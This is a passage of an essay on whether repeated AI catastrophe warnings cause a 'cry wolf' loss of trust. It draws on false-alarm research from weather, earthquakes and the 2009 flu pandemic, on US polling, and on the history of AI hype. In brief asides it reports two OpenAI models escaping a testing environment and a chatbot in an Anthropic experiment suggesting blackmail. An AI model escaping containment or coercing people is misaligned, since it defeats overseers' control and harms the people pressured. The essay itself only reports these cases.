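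About 58% also said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions. But 44% said it would make them more critical of future warnings, and 38% said they would second-guess them. Some people must have given both kinds of answer, and it can be sensible to respond in both ways. When a warning turned out to be false, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, with no significant rise in anger.

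It is likelier that cautious people notice more false alarms than that false alarms make people more obedient. A father who carries three children down to the basement will remember that no tornado came, while a neighbour who slept through the warning won't. The official ratio may have shown no effect because it was already high in these counties. It averaged about 87%, and around 30% of the respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. If people lose most of their confidence as the ratio rises from, say, 40% to 70%, a survey in the Southeast would miss it.

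| Evidence | Where false alarms are more common | People who think false alarms are common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tornado casualties, 1986–2004 | More deaths and injuries | Not measured |
| Interviews after 17 storms or warnings | Less likely to act | No clear difference |
| Regional survey with an imaginary warning | See the warnings as less accurate | Less trust, and less likely to say they would act |
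| Four surveys in the Southeast | No clear difference | Slightly more likely to act |

Lim and colleagues conclude that a forecaster who is undecided about a tornado warning should issue it. That advice is riskier than it sounds, because Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms affect casualties about as much as the length of advance notice does.

### A laboratory test

Researchers can randomly assign false alarms to volunteers, which they can't do with counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to manage a town's roads in winter. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to pay for salt or risk a much larger penalty if the roads froze. Some also received computer-generated advice on when to salt. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research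 Suggests*, 354 people took part.

The aid recommended salt 45 times in its normal version, and 29 of those recommendations (64%) were false alarms. The advice was still good, because salt was cheap compared with the penalty. A more cautious version recommended salt 56 times, and 38 of those recommendations (68%) were false alarms. People who used the more cautious version trusted it less, followed it less often and made worse decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn described this as the first significant cry-wolf effect they knew of in a controlled experiment on weather decisions, though the effect was only moderate.

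Reducing false alarms below the normal level didn't noticeably improve compliance. Telling people the probability of freezing did more to improve both compliance and the quality of their decisions. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) presents the study as relevant to evacuation orders, but a student who loses imaginary money is under much less pressure than a family deciding whether to leave home.

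In other experiments with the same task, people who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts more than people who saw only a temperature, even when the forecasts were poor. The wording may matter. Adding a statement such as "20 out of 100 days like this" to the aid's advice raised trust significantly compared with a bare forecast, but the equivalent "20% chance" made little difference. Explaining how the aid worked didn't raise trust. When people began with a run of bad forecasts, their trust didn't recover after the forecasts improved.

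*The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* extends the finding to tornadoes. In two experiments, people who saw the chance of a tornado understood the risk better and trusted the warning more than people who saw only the usual outline of the threatened area. But colour-coding the map led to several misunderstandings.

### Two hurricanes that missed

In 1996 South Carolina had something close to a natural experiment. The governor ordered people to leave the coast before Hurricane Bertha, and later that season he gave an almost identical order before Hurricane Fran. Both hurricanes came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) describes what Dow and Susan Cutter found when their team interviewed 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach outside large shops, less than two weeks after Fran.

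More people left for Fran (60%) than for Bertha (42%), which suggests that Bertha hadn't taught people to ignore the governor. Fran was the stronger storm, however, so the increase could hide a small cry-wolf effect. The researchers also asked people for their reasons. About 21% said they wouldn't leave next time, but only a few of them blamed false alarms. Most thought their homes were safe, and 81% of them had already stayed put for both storms.

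Only about 6% to 8% of people named the governor's office as the most reliable source of information, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel, a television station. Among those who said that their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% mentioned an official order. Dow describes a significant loss of credibility for officials, but the interviews can't really show a loss, because nobody had asked these people about the governor before Bertha. The interviews do suggest that people kept responding to hurricanes partly because they could follow a storm's track themselves and didn't have to rely on officials.

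Research on a wider set of hurricanes supports the South Carolina result. *Annotated Bibliography for Public Risk Communication on Warnings for Public Protective Actions*, by Mileti, Bandy and colleagues (2006), includes Earl Baker's review of surveys after at least a dozen hurricanes between 1961 and 1989. Baker concluded that the great majority of people who evacuate unnecessarily for one hurricane will still evacuate for later ones.

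### Earthquakes that didn't come

People find it much harder to check an earthquake prediction for themselves. In 1990 Iben Browning, a climatologist and business consultant, gave a 50% chance of a magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, between 1 and 5 December. The Christian Science Monitor's *Not Even Once in a Blue Moon* explains that he expected the alignment of the sun and moon to strain the ground. Earthquake scientists generally dismissed the idea. But a Memphis newspaper had introduced him as the man who predicted the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, and Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the “earthquake”* describes months of headlines across the middle of the country.

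No earthquake came. Erwin Atwood and Ann Marie Major questioned a panel of residents before and after the predicted date. After this single failed prediction, almost 47% said they would pay less attention to a future earthquake prediction, while about 17% said they would pay more. This is the clearest sign of a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory.

It is less clear that the effect was harmful. It is useful to learn to ignore business consultants with theories about the moon, but it would be a problem to ignore the US Geological Survey, and answers to a question about "a future earthquake prediction" don't show whose predictions people would ignore. The scare also did some good. Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *December 3, 1990* credits Browning with making people in the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them. *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't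 happen* (Major and Atwood, 1997) reports that some people found the news coverage more believable than before, while others found it less believable or didn't change their minds.

A prediction of disaster failed in Japan in July 2025. It came from a comic whose author had dreamed of a disaster, and people across East Asia took it to mean 5 July. *When Prophecy Failed in July 2025, Japan* (Sakakibara and Ozono, 2026) surveyed 318 adults two days before the date and again five days after it. Few had believed the prediction. Their average belief beforehand was 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 7, but afterwards they remembered it as 1.89. They also remembered less anxiety and less stockpiling than they had reported at the time. Those who had believed the prediction more tended to become more willing to count a somewhat later disaster as fulfilling it.

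Sakakibara and Ozono didn't test whether people ignored later warnings. If people forget that a warning frightened them, they may not feel that it fooled them, which could weaken a cry-wolf effect. Faulty memory is also a problem for other studies in this field. Lim's respondents described what they had done about past tornadoes, and some had known for months or years how those storms turned out.

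### The 2009 influenza pandemic

The swine flu pandemic of 2009 is the closest of these cases to the charge against AI companies, because critics accused health experts of exaggerating a threat for commercial gain. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June 2009, about two months after a new strain of flu appeared in North America. Several governments had agreed in advance to buy vaccine if WHO did this, so drug companies stood to make a lot of money from the decision.

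WHO was right that the virus was spreading around the world, but it was milder than many people had feared. In July 2009 British officials gave a worst case of 65,000 deaths in the United Kingdom; the official count eventually reached 457. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, although researchers later estimated the true number at between 150,000 and 575,000. The worst-case figures looked like false alarms to people who had mistaken them for forecasts.

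#### The inquiries

Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, asked the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, to investigate what he called "faked pandemics". Paul Flynn, a British politician, wrote the Assembly's June 2010 report. He accused health authorities of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear, and criticised WHO for refusing to name the members of the emergency committee that advised it. That same month the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism revealed that scientists who had helped to write WHO's earlier guidance on pandemic drugs had done paid work for the drugs' manufacturers, and that WHO had not disclosed this.

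A committee that reviewed the episode for WHO disagreed with much of this in 2011. Its chairman was Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine. The committee found no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision, and pointed out that WHO had declared a pandemic only once the spread of the virus was undeniable. It agreed that WHO should have been more open about its advisers and said more about how severe the disease was.

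Flynn and the *BMJ* showed that some advisers had a financial interest, but not that they overstated the danger. An adviser with no such interest might have given the same advice, since nobody knew in the spring of 2009 how deadly the virus would be. But WHO kept names and payments secret, which made it harder for honest advisers to show that money hadn't influenced them.

#### What happened to trust

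The effect on trust seems to have differed widely between countries. In France, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general rose from about 9% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. Seasonal flu vaccination among the elderly and others at high risk fell from about 60% in the winter of the pandemic to about 52% the next winter. England had also bought far more pandemic vaccine than it used, but seasonal flu vaccination among people over 65 stayed at about 72% to 73%, then rose to 74%.

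A warning that seemed to fail didn't automatically damage later campaigns. The French government also made mistakes, such as giving the vaccine in special centres and largely bypassing family doctors, whom patients trusted. Many people worried that a new vaccine was unsafe, which is different from doubting that flu was dangerous. The French figures are consistent with a cry-wolf effect, but they can't show how much of the fall was due to the alarm and how much to the vaccine.

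False alarms may also affect the people who give warnings. WHO didn't declare the West African Ebola outbreak an international emergency until August 2014, by which time nearly 1,000 people had died. Some observers think the criticism over swine flu had made WHO reluctant to raise the alarm.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

The weather studies probably understate how much failed warnings could damage AI companies' credibility. A family that heeds a tornado warning spends half an hour in the basement, so people can forgive many false alarms. Acting on a warning about catastrophic AI may mean supporting expensive rules or a slower industry. Frontier labs also sell the technology they warn about, whereas the National Weather Service earns nothing from frightening people.

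People on the South Carolina coast could watch the storm approach on television and decide for themselves. Few people can judge for themselves whether AI might escape human control, so they depend more on whether they trust the speaker. In that respect, AI warnings are more like Browning's New Madrid earthquake prediction, where a single failure did noticeable damage. The comparison is unfair to the labs in one way, because earthquake scientists rejected Browning's theory, while many AI researchers outside the companies take the risk of catastrophe seriously.

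Weather researchers treat trust and stated intentions as poor substitutes for behaviour, since what matters in a tornado is whether people take shelter. Most people have no comparable way to protect themselves from AI. They can mainly influence the danger through what they believe and whom they vote for, so a fall in trust or attention does harm even if nobody's daily behaviour changes. This makes the survey results from New Madrid and France more relevant to AI than they first appear, and the reassuring evacuation figures from South Carolina less relevant.

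The evidence on probabilities is harder to apply. Volunteers in the road-salting experiments, like Bolton and Katok's students, soon learned how each forecast turned out, which nobody can do with forecasts of extinction. Stating the odds may still help, because it tells people in advance that the harm will probably not happen. But in 2009 many people took the British worst-case figure as a prediction, even though officials had labelled it a worst case.

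The swine flu case is also an imperfect guide to how suspicion of a commercial motive would affect warnings about AI. A vaccine maker profits from a warning only if governments respond by buying its vaccine. If critics are right that talk of danger helps sell AI, a lab can profit even when everyone ignores the danger and buys the product. That gives a suspicious listener more reason to discount the warning than a French patient had in 2009. But the labs' financial interest is already public, so they are less likely to face the kind of revelation that embarrassed WHO.

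## How the public has responded to repeated AI warnings

Warnings about AI catastrophe have been frequent since the spring of 2023, but polls show that concern in the United States mostly hasn't fallen. It should have fallen if each warning had made people a little less willing to believe the next. One measure of fear about extinction dropped between 2023 and 2024, but it soon rose again.

Polling is only a rough test of the cry-wolf effect, because most of the warnings, including Coxon's and Hubinger's, haven't had time to be proved wrong. Polls can show whether people have tired of hearing about the danger, but not how they will react if the decade ends without the predicted harm.

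### Questions that pollsters repeated

Our World in Data considers long-run, comparable data on public opinion about AI rare because most surveys give only a snapshot. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) includes one of the longer series, based on a question about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, soon after chatbots became popular, and has hardly changed since.

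The polling company YouGov asks more directly about extinction. In April 2023, it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". About 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all (YouGov, 2023). The total was 43% in a smaller poll that November (YouGov, 2023), 36% in late 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*), and 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

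The share of respondents who expect AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was 53% in September, according to a later release with the same main title, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
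| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46%, then 43% | 36% | 37%, then 43% | See below |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | – | – | 44% | 55%, then 53% |

The fall from 46% to 36% is consistent with a cry-wolf effect and is too large to blame on sampling error. But the 46% in April 2023 may have been a brief peak, since YouGov asked the question less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause. Concern also rose from 37% to 43% in 2025, while the warnings continued. This rise is less certain than the earlier fall. The June poll had a margin of error of about four points, so if the March poll was of similar size, a six-point change is only just larger than chance would normally produce.

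YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates became much less worried, overall concern was probably higher than in 2023. Liberals and conservatives lived through the same three years of warnings, so repetition alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried.

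The first row of the table is flat overall, but age groups moved in different directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell at every survey, from 59% to 56%, 52% and then 47%. That decline could be a cry-wolf effect, but these people may also have got used to AI at work, and the question doesn't mention catastrophe. The group's membership also changed, since someone aged 62 in 2023 was in the oldest group by 2026.

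### How worried Americans were in autumn 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that the polling centre AP-NORC carried out in late September. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely to think it was developing too quickly (76%), but most Republicans (54%) thought so too.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) had found 63% giving a similar answer in February. But 16% of people in that survey said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the September survey gave an opinion, so the two figures aren't evidence that opinion held steady. Small differences between questions can also matter. In a mid-May poll described by YouGov (2026), 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59%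 of independents gave that answer to a similar question, so the overall figure must have been lower. Opinion might have changed in three weeks, but the wording is a more likely explanation.

A Quinnipiac University poll found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Comparing that figure with the 43% from June 2025 may overstate how much fear grew, because people can more easily agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. The September poll also came soon after Coxon's resignation, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage.

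People can be very concerned about something they think is unlikely, as parents may be about kidnapping. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which about 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. When YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 16% chose AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change.

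The gap between 27% and 6% could mean that people have stopped responding to warnings they still believe, but without an earlier poll on the same questions, nobody can tell whether the gap has grown. Voters may also rank AI low because they don't think their vote will affect it, or because they're worried about paying the rent.

People do support action when a pollster suggests it. In September, 86% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Asked about the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. These answers are evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect, although respondents give up nothing by supporting a rule in a survey.

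### Believing the warning and distrusting the company

In the same September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% were both worried and distrustful. Distrust of AI executives doesn't stop many people from fearing what the executives warn about.

Distrust of AI companies may even increase fear of AI. In Aesop's fable, the villagers who distrust the boy become less afraid of wolves, but they might become more afraid if he bred the wolves himself. Someone who thinks Anthropic is careless has an extra reason to worry about its models, while someone who thinks it is lying to raise money has a reason to relax, yet both would tell a pollster that they don't trust the company.

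Gottfried and colleagues asked a slightly clearer question, about responsibility, and found that about six in ten adults weren't confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. These adults may still believe the companies' warnings. Trust in business also hasn't declined steadily since the warnings began. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes to AI, including how businesses use it, improved for two years before cooling in 2026.

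An experiment could test whether suspicion of marketing weakens a warning by showing participants the same statement about extinction, randomly attributed to a lab's chief executive, a researcher who had resigned or a university professor. If suspicion matters, participants should believe the chief executive least, and the gap should be wider among those who have just read that the executive's company is about to sell shares.

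Some people in business think the warnings have alarmed the public too much. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, compares Amodei with airlines. By the 1930s, airlines avoided any hint of danger in their advertisements, and they later dropped the word "safe". She argues that talking about safety reassures engineers and corporate buyers but makes everyone else think of danger. Her example is an Anthropic television commercial that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman said he had thought the commercial was satire.

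Unlike the cheerful commercials Serazio studied, this one shows that at least one lab has tried frightening images on the general public. Gioino has no figures on how viewers responded. Amodei denies that his warnings, or those of any other AI chief executive, have soured the public on AI. He blames the industry for not yet delivering enough of the benefits it has promised, such as cures for diseases. The polls can't show whether his explanation or hers is right, but both assume that people are listening to what the industry tells them.

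### Why more views don't mean more belief

Another test for fatigue is whether new warnings get less attention than old ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares posts on X by researchers who resigned. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days in September 2026, at least 16 times as many. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, put the figure for Coxon's post at 142 million.

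That is evidence against the idea that the public has stopped paying attention. But Mrinank Sharma's resignation post in February 2026 reached only about a million people's screens in its first 48 hours. Someone comparing Leike's post with Sharma's that month might have concluded that people were tired of resigning researchers, and would have been wrong seven months later. Three posts are too few to show a trend in either direction.

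View counts also don't measure what readers thought. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and can count the same person more than once. People who thought Coxon was a crank, or that the whole thing was a stunt to help the share sale, added to the total whenever they looked at the post. Any who shared it to mock it would have shown it to their followers too.

Lichtenberg suggests two reasons why Coxon reached so many more people. The public had turned against data centres early in 2026, so an angry audience already existed. The post may also have set off what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon was right.

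Lichtenberg exaggerates in calling Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Leike criticised one company's priorities, while Coxon warned of a threat to everyone's lives and had Hubinger's public support. Either difference could have attracted readers.

The politicians' reaction is somewhat better evidence than the view count that people believed the warning, because a politician who repeats a warning takes a small risk of looking foolish. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses competition with China, had called the risk "scary as hell". Democrats called for new rules. But politicians also follow their voters, so they may have been reacting to the attention the warning received as much as to its argument.

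### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Critics who call the warnings a distraction are right only if people care less about present harms as they worry more about extinction. The complaint spread widely in 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites an article titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in a 2025 study in the journal *PNAS*. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about harms it was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), stories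 about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about current harms. Participants were also more worried about current harms than about catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so anxious people could not have chosen the frightening ones. But reading a few headlines is much weaker exposure than hearing about extinction for three years. People who rate dangers one at a time can also call them all serious, and might answer differently if they had to divide $100 between research on extinction and research on discrimination.

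The polls fit the experimental result fairly well. Between March and June 2025, while concern about extinction rose by six points, YouGov found that the share of respondents who were very concerned about misleading deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%. Concern also rose by similar amounts about dependence on technology, lost creativity and less time spent with other people. If extinction had been taking attention away from these subjects, concern about at least some of them should have fallen.

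#### News space and lawmakers' time

Defenders of the distraction claim can reply that although a worried reader can take on another worry, a newspaper has only one front page, and a committee that spends a morning on rogue AI can't spend the same morning on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

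Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a fairness and accountability nonprofit, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that funding for opposing camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, even though AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. She is well placed to notice this, but she also represents one of the causes competing for attention.

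The response to data centres suggests that extinction warnings don't always stop people from acting on present harms. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both moved to pause or restrict data centre construction in the summer of 2026, and that data centres became a prominent issue in the midterm elections. Politicians acted on higher electricity bills in a year full of extinction warnings. The warnings may still have drawn attention away from discrimination by algorithms, which is harder for voters to see than an electricity bill.

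A researcher could properly test for crowding out by counting articles, hearings and bills on each subject before and after major warnings, using totals as well as shares. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in a year, 60 of them on present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings, it publishes 200, with 80 on present harms. A critic could call the fall in share from 60% to 40% a distraction, but readers are getting 20 more articles on present harms. If a committee has a fixed number of hearings, however, a smaller share would mean fewer hearings on those harms.

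### What else could have raised concern

A cry-wolf effect could be reducing public concern even where concern has risen or held steady. For example, if bad news about AI raised concern by ten points over three years while tiredness with the warnings lowered it by ten, polls would show no change.

According to Lichtenberg, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 asking the government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. The letter followed an incident in which two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment. Such an incident can frighten people who have never heard of the letter. It can also make earlier warnings look more believable, whereas a false alarm makes them look less so.

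People also worry about AI taking jobs. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture driverless trucks running up and down his motorway all day and night. Fear for one's own job probably doesn't explain the rise in extinction fears in 2025, though, because YouGov found that the share of workers worried about losing work to AI had stayed at about 35% since July 2023.

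Many more people have now used AI themselves. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of adults use chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, although the question had changed. An early YouGov survey found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using a chatbot may make people more afraid of future ones. Alternatively, people fascinated by AI may both use it more and read more about its dangers.

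Campaigners have also been paying for warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got about 8,000 views in total from its own videos and 1.6 million from a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator. Another YouTuber, Drew Spartz, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", using a detail from Anthropic's paper, after which it reached 10 million views. People who saw it may have become more worried about AI without hearing from a company executive.

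Party politics probably explains part of the split between liberals and conservatives. President Trump has argued against slowing AI down, and 67% of adults disapprove of how he handles AI. Some liberals may have become more afraid of AI because they distrust the government in charge of it, while some conservatives may have become less willing to admit a fear that their opponents now share.

### What a panel study would have to measure

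Separating the effect of repetition from all this would take a panel study, which questions the same people several times. Repeated polls of different people are the nearest substitute, but they can't show who changed their mind or why. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same core questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, but both rounds ended before Coxon resigned.

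Researchers would need to record which warnings each person had heard, who gave them, and whether the person thought earlier ones had failed. They should ask separately how likely the person thinks a catastrophe is by a given date, whether the person trusts the speaker, and which policies the person supports. Otherwise they might mistake growing dislike of Sam Altman for growing doubt about the danger. They would also need to ask about other influences, including people's jobs, politics and use of chatbots.

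The study should do more than observe people, because those who hear the most warnings are often those who follow AI most closely. It should send real warnings to randomly chosen participants over a year, two to one group and twelve to each of the others. Some of those who get twelve would also read follow-up reports about warnings that came to little, such as the one about GPT-2, while others would read about predictions that came true, such as Anthropic's about rival models' hacking skills. At the end, everyone would read the same new warning.

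If people who had received twelve warnings without any follow-up believed the new one less than people who had received two, repetition itself would be reducing belief. If belief fell mainly among those who had read about failures, people would be judging the warnings by their track record, as the cry-wolf effect requires. The difference could be modest, as it often was for tornado warnings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in belief from 50% to 45%, the study would need roughly 1,600 people in each group at the end, which is more than the total sample in many national polls.

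The study would also need to keep its participants. People who are sick of hearing about AI are probably the most likely to stop answering surveys about it, and losing them would make the public look more attentive than it is. The researchers could pay people who drop out to answer one last question about the new warning.

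## Where warnings fit in the history of AI hype

Researchers have made dramatic claims about AI since the 1950s. Twice they promised far more than they could deliver and lost much of their funding. Anyone who calls today's safety warnings hype is comparing them, at least loosely, with those promises.

### What a promise does before anyone can check it

Sociologists of expectations study how predictions about a technology affect what people do now, whether or not the predictions come true. Brown and Michael argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) that predictions matter most before anyone has a working product, because researchers still have to persuade others to fund one.

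Harro van Lente describes a technological promise as an unspoken contract. Suppose a biologist says that a new technique could cure a disease. The claim attracts reporters, patients and a funding agency, and rival laboratories start similar projects because they don't want to miss out. The agency then expects results by a certain date, so the possibility has become an obligation. A few years later, people compare the results with the promise, and a failure can badly damage the field's reputation. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes promises working this way at every level, from a single research group to national policy.

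Brown and Michael's example is the transplanting of animal organs into people. In the early 1990s, genetic engineering seemed to have solved rejection, and one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. A researcher later recalled heart surgeons talking as if everyone would get a pig's heart at fifty. By the time of the interviews, the excitement had gone, and some of those who admitted their mistake were now confident about stem cells. A biotechnologist who worked closer to the research expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls".

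People who do the research usually know its weaknesses, while those who only use the results tend to be more confident. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie calls this the certainty trough. Scientists who also run companies can switch between the two attitudes, expressing doubts in the laboratory but none to investors. Amodei is one such scientist, but Coxon's account of AI executives doesn't quite fit this pattern. He said they sounded more frightened in private, so they were apparently hiding their fears from the public, not doubts about whether the technology would work.

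### How a warning resembles a promise

Predictions of catastrophe can serve many of the same purposes as hopeful promises. The extinction statement of 2023 attracted attention, and fear of careless rivals gave Anthropic's founders a reason to build their own models. People who warn of a disaster also take on an obligation to guard against it, just as someone who promises a cure has to produce one. This is partly why critics were so angry when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

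Old warnings can also serve new purposes. Brown and Michael use the term "prospecting retrospects" for how people draw on memories of past expectations to shape what happens next. For example, OpenAI later described its caution over GPT-2 as a misplaced worry, a description that supports its current approach to releasing models.

The biggest difference is that a warning gives governments a reason to restrict the work. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because they feared the experiments might create dangerous microbes. Researchers largely complied. The US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules in 1976, and that summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months.

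The field survived the restrictions. The health institutes later relaxed their rules, and when Genentech, a company built on the technique, sold shares in 1980, the price doubled on the first day. But Berg and his colleagues could not have been sure the field would recover, and for a while their warning kept scientists from doing experiments they wanted to do. An executive who warns about AI takes a similar risk, as Anthropic found when the government restricted its models.

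An unfulfilled warning also has different consequences from an unfulfilled promise. Investors lose money when a company promises a cure and doesn't find one, but if a lab predicts a catastrophe that never comes, its investors still own a working product, and probably a more valuable one. The lab may lose credibility with the public, but the people who finance it have little reason to punish it for exaggerating the danger.

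### Whether technologies follow the hype cycle

Many people expect AI to follow a hype cycle, a supposed pattern in expectations of a technology that the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. After an event draws attention to the technology, expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rise slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Gartner sells charts of the cycle to businesses as a guide to what to invest in and when.

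The curve makes a strong claim because it predicts both the fall and the recovery. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's technology databases and found that the evidence didn't fit the firm's reports well. They thought researchers could still study peaks, disappointments and recoveries, though not necessarily with Gartner's model. In the same year, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's main charts. Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that then roughly followed the curve.

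Random data can easily look like a hype cycle. Suppose the press attention a technology received in each of four years is ranked at random. In three of the 24 possible orders, attention peaks in the second year, falls in the third and partly recovers in the fourth, so one technology in eight would appear to follow the curve by chance. Anyone who can choose which years to count will find more such cases.

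Brown and Michael identify a deeper problem with stories in which optimism gives way to disappointment. People often judge that a technology is at an early stage because expectations are high, then explain the high expectations by saying it is at an early stage. This reasoning is circular, so investors can't use it to predict when the disappointment will come.

AI shows how unreliable such judgments can be. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and some commentators decided that the boom had peaked. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) discussed how far opinion had swung on that one release in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Capabilities then improved faster than most forecasters had expected. This doesn't strictly refute Gartner's curve, which describes expectations, but anyone who took the disappointment as a sign that the technology had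 stalled was wrong.

### The first AI winter

AI has had two collapses, known as AI winters. The first followed promises like the US Navy's in July 1958, when it showed reporters the perceptron, a simple neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After fifty attempts, a computer running the program learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

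In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that the simplest neural networks could not learn some basic distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. Neural networks went out of favour for more than a decade. Historians disagree about how much the book caused this, since many funders already preferred programs that reasoned with symbols and rules.

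In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill, who concluded that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows too fast for any computer. In a game with 30 possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 810,000 sequences, and looking eight ahead means about 656 billion. Methods that worked on small puzzles therefore failed on practical problems.

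Respected scientists had told Lighthill in 1972 that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised readers to judge such forecasts by comparing the field's earlier predictions with what had happened. The council cut its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities. In the United States, a 1969 law had already pushed the Defense Department towards research with direct military uses. Its research agency, DARPA, later declined to continue a speech recognition programme that had cost about $3 million a year.

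### The second AI winter

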